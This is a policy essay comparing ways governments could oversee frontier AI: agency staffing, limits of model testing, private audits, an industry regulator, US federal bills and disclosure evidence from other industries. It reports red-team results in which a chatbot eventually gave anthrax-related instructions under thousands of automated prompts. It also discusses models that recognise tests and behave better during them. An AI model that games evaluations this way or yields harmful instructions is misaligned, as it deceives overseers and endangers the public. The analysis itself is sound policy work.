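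The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Office can interview company staff during investigations and that the EU can fine companies or shut them out of its market. The Office's staffing has not caught up with those powers. The two units that enforce the Act employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

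The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more enforcement posts for 2027, if the budget allows. The contracts initially last one year, and candidates must be EU citizens. The British institute has been less restrictive, and an American leads its team that attacks models' safeguards. If the Commission fills every post, the two units will have about 111 people. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

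California's emergency office does not test models. Its two proposed staff would set up the channels developers use to file confidential reports. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, so someone must also pick out the serious reports. The office has gained some expertise, since Michael Chen, who wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and others, now works there. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

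### What public testers have found

The Star reports that the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one exercise, four experts asked a chatbot for help making anthrax, and it refused. They then used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

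The institute also tests what models can do without restrictions. It built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. This spring it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. The findings gave outsiders an independent check on Anthropic's earlier warning that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, which might otherwise have looked like marketing.

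These results contradict the simple version of the premise, that officials cannot evaluate frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Developers use the results to strengthen their safeguards, so the work is evidently useful even to people who know the models far better than officials do. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws were new to the developers, because the institute keeps much of its research private.

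But an official who must approve or refuse a model needs more than a list of flaws. If testers can break the safeguards on every leading model, a rule requiring unbreakable safeguards would ban them all. The agency would need a finer measure, such as how many hours an expert takes to succeed, and would have to decide how many hours are enough. The result also depends on how long testers keep trying, since a team that gave up on ChatGPT after five hours might have reported that its safeguards held.

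### Limits that developers share

A test stops being useful once the best models pass it easily. If a model and its successor both complete all 32 steps of the network attack in every attempt, their scores are identical even if the successor is far more dangerous. IFP assumes that government tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic given how quickly models have improved at the network attack. Publishing a test makes it outdated even sooner, because the questions can end up in training data. Keeping it secret avoids this, but other scientists cannot check whether the test is any good.

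Rare failures are difficult to rule out even with a good test. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard, and all of them fail. If the safeguard fails 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but they would need about 3,000 attempts to be as confident that it is below 0.1 percent. A program can send 3,000 prompts in an afternoon, but running 3,000 tests in which a model works by itself for a day would be expensive.

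A larger sample does not help if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary tasks, recognises 90 percent of tests, and always behaves well in those it recognises. Testers will see it misbehave only 0.5 percent of the time, a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. The British institute is studying whether models do this. Testers could make their tests more like real work, but this is one area where government testers need the developer's help, because it has the records of that work.

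Developers are also short of time. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for safety tests before it used Mythos widely inside the company, and the June executive order offers the government at most 30 days with a model. In those 30 days, the government has to set up the tests, run them, check whether surprising results are real, and test again after the developer fixes any problems. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute published guidance in October on gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

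Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that there is not enough time, and OpenAI admitted in its dispute with the Midas Project that there is no definitive test. These limits weaken the case for approval, because an agency would often have to decide on poor evidence. They also weaken disclosure, because a company cannot report what it does not know.

### How many people would reviews take?

If an agency had to complete 30 reviews a year, and each took ten people four weeks, it would need 1,200 person-weeks of work (30 × 10 × 4). If each person works 46 weeks a year, after holidays and other leave, that requires about 26 full-time staff. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. The 26 reviewers would cost about $9.1 million a year, nearly all of the American centre's yearly appropriation.

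This covers only the people who carry out reviews, but staff are also needed to build tests and replace those that have become too easy for newer models. IFP's plan allots $24.6 million to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. It also assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff. Applying both ratios to the example gives a rough estimate of the full team's size.

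| Work | Calculation | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out 30 reviews | 1,200 ÷ 46 | 26 |
| Building and updating tests | 26 × 1.8 | 47 |
| Management and support | 73 ÷ 10, or 73 ÷ 6 | 7 to 12 |
| Total | | 80 to 85 |

At $350,000 each, these people would cost $28 to $30 million. IFP's allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing would add roughly 30 percent, bringing the total to just under $40 million, about half the British institute's budget. The figure for building tests is the least certain, because IFP's $24.6 million also covers writing standards and a small agency might reuse others' tests.

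The example still leaves out several things that would raise the total:

- Releases may come in bunches. With 26 reviewers, the agency can run two reviews at a time. If five developers submit models in the same month, it needs 50 people or a queue.
- Reviewers are not interchangeable. A biologist who has nothing to do in March cannot take over a cyber review.
- Developers modify their models. If each of the 30 models has two substantial updates a year and each update needs a full review, the agency has 90 reviews to do and needs 78 reviewers.
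- Companies will dispute refusals, and the people who ran the tests will have to spend weeks explaining them to lawyers and judges.

However, the agency may need to do fewer than 30 reviews if the law covers only a handful of developers and lets it skip models that add little to an earlier one. The agency could also check the developer's own tests instead of repeating them, as *Certified Safe* proposes, though it would then miss dangers the developer had not looked for.

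### Is the shortage a choice?

A government that lacks reviewers could hire them. IFP estimates that the American centre would need $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, to do all the work the Trump administration's AI plan assigns to it. If the United States spent the same share of its budget on testing as Britain does, the centre would receive $850 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced his bill in June. The administration has requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal 2027.

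Developers could pay instead. Splitting $40 million across 30 reviews gives a fee of about $1.3 million per model, or about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the state offices' running costs, and drug companies pay fees towards the review of their medicines. But fees make an agency depend on the companies it regulates, a common worry about industry-funded regulators.

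Pay is a smaller obstacle than it seems. No government will match industry packages worth millions, but Britain has built a respected team with salaries capped near the top of the ordinary American federal scale, and IFP notes that NIST can already pay senior researchers above that scale. Secondments are quicker than hiring, because federal law lets agencies borrow staff from one another, though IFP considers this a stopgap. Borrowing staff from a developer would be riskier, since they would be testing their employer's model or a competitor's. To avoid a similar conflict of interest, Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

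So the shortage is partly a choice, but a legislature cannot fix it on the day it passes a law. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described senior posts that stayed empty after the office opened, including the head of its safety unit. If an approval law takes effect before the agency is staffed, the agency must either delay safe models or approve models it has barely examined. A sensible law would require developers to give access at once, but delay the agency's power to refuse a model until it can complete reviews on time. Money also cannot buy tests that have not been developed, although it can pay for the research to develop them.

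### Disclosure needs expert readers too

Governments also need experts to judge what developers disclose, so the argument that they lack experts counts against disclosure too, though less heavily. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards held against every attack. An ordinary official would file the report, but someone who had spent six hours breaking a similar model would ask how long the developer's testers kept trying, and would become suspicious if the answer was 40 minutes. A lawyer comparing the report with the logs would find no violation, because nothing in the report is false.

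Much of the work does not require an AI scientist. The European Commission is recruiting operations staff for its enforcement teams to sort incoming messages and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines, and paralegals to organise evidence. They could catch a missing risk tier or a late incident report as easily as a scientist could. California's proposed budget included eight posts and $2.2 million for the attorney general's department to implement SB 53, in addition to the two posts at the emergency office. The total is ten posts and about $2.8 million, less than a third of the cost of the 26 reviewers alone.

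This comparison makes disclosure look somewhat better than it should, because California's figures are based on the assumption that few cases become large. The lawsuit against OpenAI, for instance, will probably need expert witnesses on how to monitor AI agents. According to an analysis for the California Legislature of an earlier version of SB 53, the eight posts would go to attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with money for outside consultants.

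Outside researchers can point out weak evidence in the published reports for free, but they cannot see the confidential summaries of internal deployment. California's own officials therefore have to notice if a summary rests on 40 minutes of testing. The state could prepare for this without building a laboratory by hiring a few people who have tested models themselves and letting them question developers about their filings.

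## Audits, industry bodies and reserve inspection powers

A government that has too few testers can have others do the checking. It can require developers to hire private auditors, let the industry police itself under official supervision, or leave routine testing to developers and step in only when something looks wrong. The table gives an example of each.

| | Private audit, as in Illinois | Industry body | Reserve inspection, as in the EU |
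|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | An outside auditor | The body's own examiners | The developer, then the AI Office or its experts if needed |
| Who pays? | The developer | The industry | The developer for its own tests, the public for the Office's |
| Who chooses the checker? | The developer | The body's board | The AI Office |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody | The body, subject to appeal | The European Commission |

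### What an auditor can attest

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this requirement the main difference between the Illinois bill and the California and New York laws. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its safety framework, which the developer wrote itself.

An audit like this fills a gap in disclosure laws. In the water utility example, the false figure was exposed only because an engineer came forward, but an auditor with access to the logs would probably have found it without her.

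However, the audit holds a developer only to what its framework promises. Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers, tested and released their models in the same way, but only Alder had promised specific tests and limits. Alder's auditor would report three breaches and Birch's could honestly report none, so a customer comparing the reports would think Birch was more careful.

To attest that a model is safe, an auditor would need a safety standard and tests that show whether the model meets it. One federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), supplies a standard. It would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would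 judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Alder's model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $20 trillion disaster. It meets the standard if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 400 ($50 billion ÷ $20 trillion). A verifier who estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 would calculate an expected loss of $20 billion and be satisfied, while one who estimates it at 1 in 100 would calculate $200 billion and object. There is no record of past AI disasters to show which estimate is right, so a verifier who signs the report would be giving an informed opinion.

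That opinion could still be valuable, because the verifier would see the company's unredacted records, talk to its staff and examine models used only in-house. But the bill attaches weak consequences to it. If the verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier then states whether this is enough. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the advice, though Commerce could write rules requiring some corrections. Even after a damning report, the company could generally keep selling the model unless Commerce found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

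Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers' models. An early version of SB 813 gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries their models caused. Such a defence would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also reward them for finding the most lenient certifier, and injured people would bear the cost.

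### When the audited company pays

There is good experimental evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they audit, though it comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit yearly reports from private environmental auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

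Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group hired their auditors as before. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the researchers measured the share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

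The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements. But incompetence is unlikely to explain the original results, because some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one.

A simple calculation shows why assignment may matter so much. Suppose an auditor finds that Alder skipped some of its promised tests. If the auditor reports this, Alder will hire somebody else next year, and the auditor will lose $3 million in profit. If the auditor keeps quiet and the regulator finds out, it will lose a licence worth $10 million. The regulator rechecks one audit in five and always finds the hidden breach, so the expected loss from keeping quiet is $2 million, which is less than the loss from reporting.

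- Reporting the breach costs the auditor $3 million.
- Hiding it costs 20% × $10 million = $2 million on average.

The auditor therefore does better by not reporting a breach, and the regulator would have to recheck more than 30 percent of audits to change that. If the regulator assigned the auditor instead, Alder could not punish the auditor for an honest report, and even occasional rechecks would make hiding a breach not worth the risk.

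The Gujarat results apply best to checks on whether a company followed its framework, because a second auditor can look at the same calendar and logs. They apply less well to judgements of adequacy, because two teams that disagree about the chance of an AI disaster have nothing they can both measure, as two teams in Gujarat could measure the same chimney.

### How the proposals try to keep auditors honest

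In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and would not need a licence or have to meet minimum standards. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Banning payment by result does little to prevent this, because a developer can pay in full for a harsh report and hire a different evaluator the next year.

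The FRONTIER Act has stronger protections. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Commerce could order a new assessment to check an earlier one. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, supports this design because competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law. But developers would choose their own verifiers. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proved that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

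The plan closest to the Gujarat system comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* starts from the view that no healthy market for AI verification exists, so government examiners should do all the checking at first. If a market develops, a developer would need one examination by the government and another by an accredited verifier that the developer chooses. Eventually, a second verifier assigned by the government could replace most of the government's examinations.

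Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and the plan limits the share of a verifier's income that may come from one developer. If two examinations of the same company differ markedly, the regulator would investigate. ARI opposes immunity for verifiers once the public depends on their work. It would also never let verifiers decide whether a framework is adequate, which it considers a question of public policy.

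This plan needs capable government examiners from the start, so it does not solve the staffing problem that makes private audits attractive. ARI expects that as the number of models grows, the government will be short of time rather than skill. That is plausible given what the British institute has achieved, but the American centre would have to be rebuilt first.

### A FINRA for AI

Governments could also require the industry to set up its own regulator. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The law requires brokers to join FINRA, fund it and obey its rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves those rules and hears appeals.

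*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes several such proposals. In June, Google proposed an industry body called a FARO. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise, and said he wanted it working before the end of 2026. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan at the time.

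Thomas had made a similar proposal in April. He thinks the others leave out most of the details that would decide whether the body worked, so he supplies his own:

- Its board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.
- Technical staff would draft the rules, which would take effect only if a government supervisor approved them. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the response was inadequate.
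- A separate group of staff would examine how companies train and monitor their models. Every model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including models meant only for internal use.
- Companies that sell computing power would fund the body through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers.

A model must pass the tests before anyone can deploy it, so this is a form of approval in which a private body decides first. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

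The main attraction of an industry body is that it could pay market salaries. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, far more than Congress lets agencies pay. At that rate, the review team of 80 to 85 people estimated earlier would cost at most $85 million a year. Anthropic alone has $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, mostly for computing, and a levy of about 0.1% on spending of that size would nearly cover the team.

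Thomas also thinks the body would protect against political pressure. He writes that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The president could not remove the body's board members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. But a hostile president could appoint a supervisor who rejected the board's rules, so the protection is partial.

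### Would the industry capture it?

Critics worry that AI companies would write lenient rules for themselves, or strict ones that only established companies could afford. Thomas answers that independent members would hold a majority and that the supervisor could step in if the body did too little. He also expects rivalry to help, because each company wants the body to examine its competitors. For instance, a developer with excellent security would gain from a strict rule on protecting model weights.

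The rivalry argument holds for rules that burden some companies more than others. It is weaker for rules that would burden them all about equally, such as a 30-day wait before every release, because every member would benefit from blocking such a rule. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so a few of them would struggle to control the rest, but the AI body might have five or six large members whose executives already know one another.

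Thomas's method for choosing independent board members also gives the industry more influence than its minority of seats implies. A candidate would need separate majorities of the independent members and the industry members. He wants people whom both sides respect, but this rule lets the companies block anyone they expect to be strict. Although they could not choose the independent majority alone, over several years they could keep their toughest critics out of it. Letting the industry members comment on candidates without giving them a veto would be safer.

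Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same high salaries, industry funding and freedom to write rules quickly, but he doubts it ever would. Congress has not created the industry body either, and Thomas thinks compulsory membership would require a statute. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version whose members would be exempt from antitrust law while they worked on safety rules.

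### Inspection powers in reserve

The EU relies first on documents and keeps stronger powers for cases where documents are not enough. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation for the AI Office. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers also send the Office their safety framework and a report on each model. Most leading American developers have signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

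Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the company complies, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The developer must provide access, which can include the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

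Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.8 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Reserve inspection powers suit an office with few testers. The AI Office can concentrate on the few models that look suspicious, while an agency that must approve every model needs enough staff to review them all. Developers also have a reason to file honest documents if an evaluation might expose dishonest ones, much as taxpayers are more careful if they expect an audit.

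But the Office still needs expert readers to notice that something is wrong. The developer also does not need permission to release a model, so an evaluation will often begin after customers have it. That may be acceptable if the company can fix a flaw with an update, but not if it has already published the model's weights.

There appears to be no public case yet of the Office using its new powers to force a model evaluation, or of the Commission withdrawing a model or fining its developer. The powers are only four months old, and the Act allows the Office to start with a confidential dialogue, so the lack of public cases does not show whether companies have changed anything in response to the powers.

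### Four federal proposals

The main proposals in the United States are the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and ARI's plan. They combine published frameworks with private audits and some power to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced on 23 July, followed from the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan.

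The table describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The entries for Anthropic's draft and the Great American AI Act rely partly on descriptions in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

| | Anthropic's draft | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces outside checks? | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Large frontier developers | Large developers for compliance, very large ones also for adequacy | Developers above 10^26 operations that spent $100 million on training in the past year |
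| Who checks? | Registered evaluators | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | Auditors yearly, licensed verifiers at least twice a year | Government examiners, later joined by accredited verifiers |
| Who licenses the checkers? | Nobody | CAISI, the federal testing centre | Commerce Department | The regulator |
| Who can stop a model? | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | No such power reported | The commerce secretary | Senior officials, for 72 hours before they must go to court |
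| What happens to state frontier AI laws? | Federal law overrides them | A three-year freeze | Federal law overrides them | Stricter ones survive |
| Status in early December 2026 | Private draft, under revision | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Introduced, under revision | Published plan, no bill |

The FRONTIER Act would also require reports that SB 53 does not. A developer would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. This rule would probably have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, which California's emergency office thought was outside SB 53.

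### Who can pull a model

The proposals differ most in how they handle emergencies. Suppose Commerce learns that criminals can use Alder's latest model to shut down power stations.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could order Alder to suspend the model that day if there was no time to hear the company first. Alder could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The first order would last at most 45 days, but the secretary could replace it with a renewable final order lasting 90 days. Until the secretary issued a final order, Alder could challenge the first one in court only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could keep a safe model off the market for six weeks without ordinary judicial review.

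ARI would also let officials issue an order that would lapse after three days unless they had asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a federal judge in Washington before anyone had to suspend a model. The judge would not defer to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

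Anthropic has reason to prefer a judge, since an order with no published reasons forced it to switch off two models in June. Its draft would protect other developers from similar treatment, but it might also give the criminals days or weeks to use Alder's model while lawyers argued. ARI's plan seems the best compromise, because it would stop the model at once and put the evidence before a judge soon afterwards.

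Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. He thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, but he considers its provisions on security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's. In CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies have done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

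The FRONTIER Act has an exclusivity rule too, and it binds even the president. It applies only when officials restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a future administration might avoid it by citing foreign military users, as Commerce did in June.

### What would happen to the state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would displace most of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois audit requirement would end before the first audit took place. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably still bring an unfair competition case like the one against OpenAI.

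The earlier Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze in June. The lawmakers feared that companies would also use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court.

Since then, the debate has moved towards a federal minimum that states could exceed. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not released the full text by 29 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the revised bill would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to improve AI, and that Obernolte had not agreed to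 the changes.

Anthropic has also promised changes to its draft bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company's head of federal affairs admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have written a separate draft on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

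None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which should help proposals that leave stricter state laws in place, though President Trump could veto them.

### Voluntary checks

Congress has yet to decide, but on 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, but a company that falsely claimed to have had the audit could still face a case for misleading the public.

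In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. ARI would give government staff a similar job, modeled on the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest American banks.

Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a yearly audit would find too late. If independent evaluators had been working at OpenAI in late May 2026, they might have learned that its models had reached the internet and could have asked what the company was doing about it weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

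But evaluators' access to unfavorable information helps the public only if they can share it. A company that invites them in voluntarily can limit what they publish, or end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Neither the accord nor the promises about embedded evaluators had become a federal legal duty by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, whether or not the developer agreed.

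## What disclosure and review have achieved in other industries

Disclosure duties and government review have little record in AI, because California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and no American law requires government approval to release a frontier model. Other industries have used both for decades. The best evidence on disclosure outside finance comes from restaurants, polluting factories and heart surgery, and the best evidence on review comes from medicines and aircraft.

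### The chain from information to conduct

Suppose a restaurant has to display a hygiene grade in its window. A passer-by sees a C and eats next door, and the owner notices the empty tables and cleans the kitchen. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil call this sequence an action cycle in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). For the cycle to work, people must see the information when they are making a decision, it must change what they choose, and their choices must give the discloser a reason to improve.

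Each step between posting a restaurant's inspection grade and improving its food can fail. Passers-by may not notice the card, or may have nowhere else to eat. The owner may also find it easier to win over the inspector than to clean the kitchen, which would raise the grade without improving the food.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, and a month after the broadcast the county voted to make restaurants start displaying a card with the grade from their latest official inspection. The rule took effect in January 1998.

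In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grade cards using inspection results, sales tax records and hospital admissions. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in about 5 percent more than it would have with a B. Since inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also checked whether fewer people fell ill. They estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

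The 20 percent figure made restaurant grading the model case for simple disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted grading. Later evidence casts doubt on the figure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the grade cards appeared. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell just as far.

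| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards introduced in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found the same apparent effect. In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The end of the outbreak seems a simpler explanation, since salmonella was already declining in both counties before 1998.

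Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so there is decent evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the cards, but little evidence that the cards prevented illness.

The grades can also be unreliable. Ho's earlier work found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project. A grade's effect also depends on where and how people see it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut it by another 9 percent.

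Advocates of AI disclosure should be cautious in citing this example, because a county official inspects the restaurant and decides its grade. The closest equivalent in AI is a government laboratory that publishes its own test results, as the British institute did for Mythos. A developer's transparency report is less comparable because the developer is reporting on itself.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

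Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which sets no limit on releases. Congress created the inventory after several disasters, including the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, showed that people living near chemical plants often did not know what was inside the plants.

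Reported releases fell by about 43 percent in the first eleven years, and the EPA credited the inventory. But nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers can't compare the trends before and after the law.

One theory was that neighbours would put pressure on polluters. Bui and Mayer (2002), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, tested whether people in Massachusetts cared enough about the figures to pay more for houses in cleaner areas. House prices did not respond significantly to the first reports or to later reductions in pollution. Even a large reduction raised prices by no more than half a percent. Pollution also fell no more where residents were better able to organise. A later national study found that news coverage of the figures lowered house prices near the biggest polluters, but only within half a mile.

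Bui and Mayer explain why residents are in a weaker position than shoppers. Shoppers who dislike the ingredients in a packaged meal can buy another one, and the manufacturer loses a sale. A resident has to sell her house, perhaps at a loss, to get away from a factory she dislikes. The factory loses nothing when she leaves and may even gain, because cheaper land makes it easier to expand.

Another theory was that investors would punish polluters. Several early studies found that heavy polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published the figures. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, pointed out that these studies had treated each company's price change as independent, although all the figures came out on the same day. After she corrected for this, the effect on oil companies was not significant.

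Bui found that oil refineries had become much cleaner, partly as a by-product of ordinary rules on other air pollutants. Refineries also released less per unit of output in states that had set their own targets for toxic chemicals. She concluded that if disclosure helped, it probably did so because state and local governments used the data to regulate.

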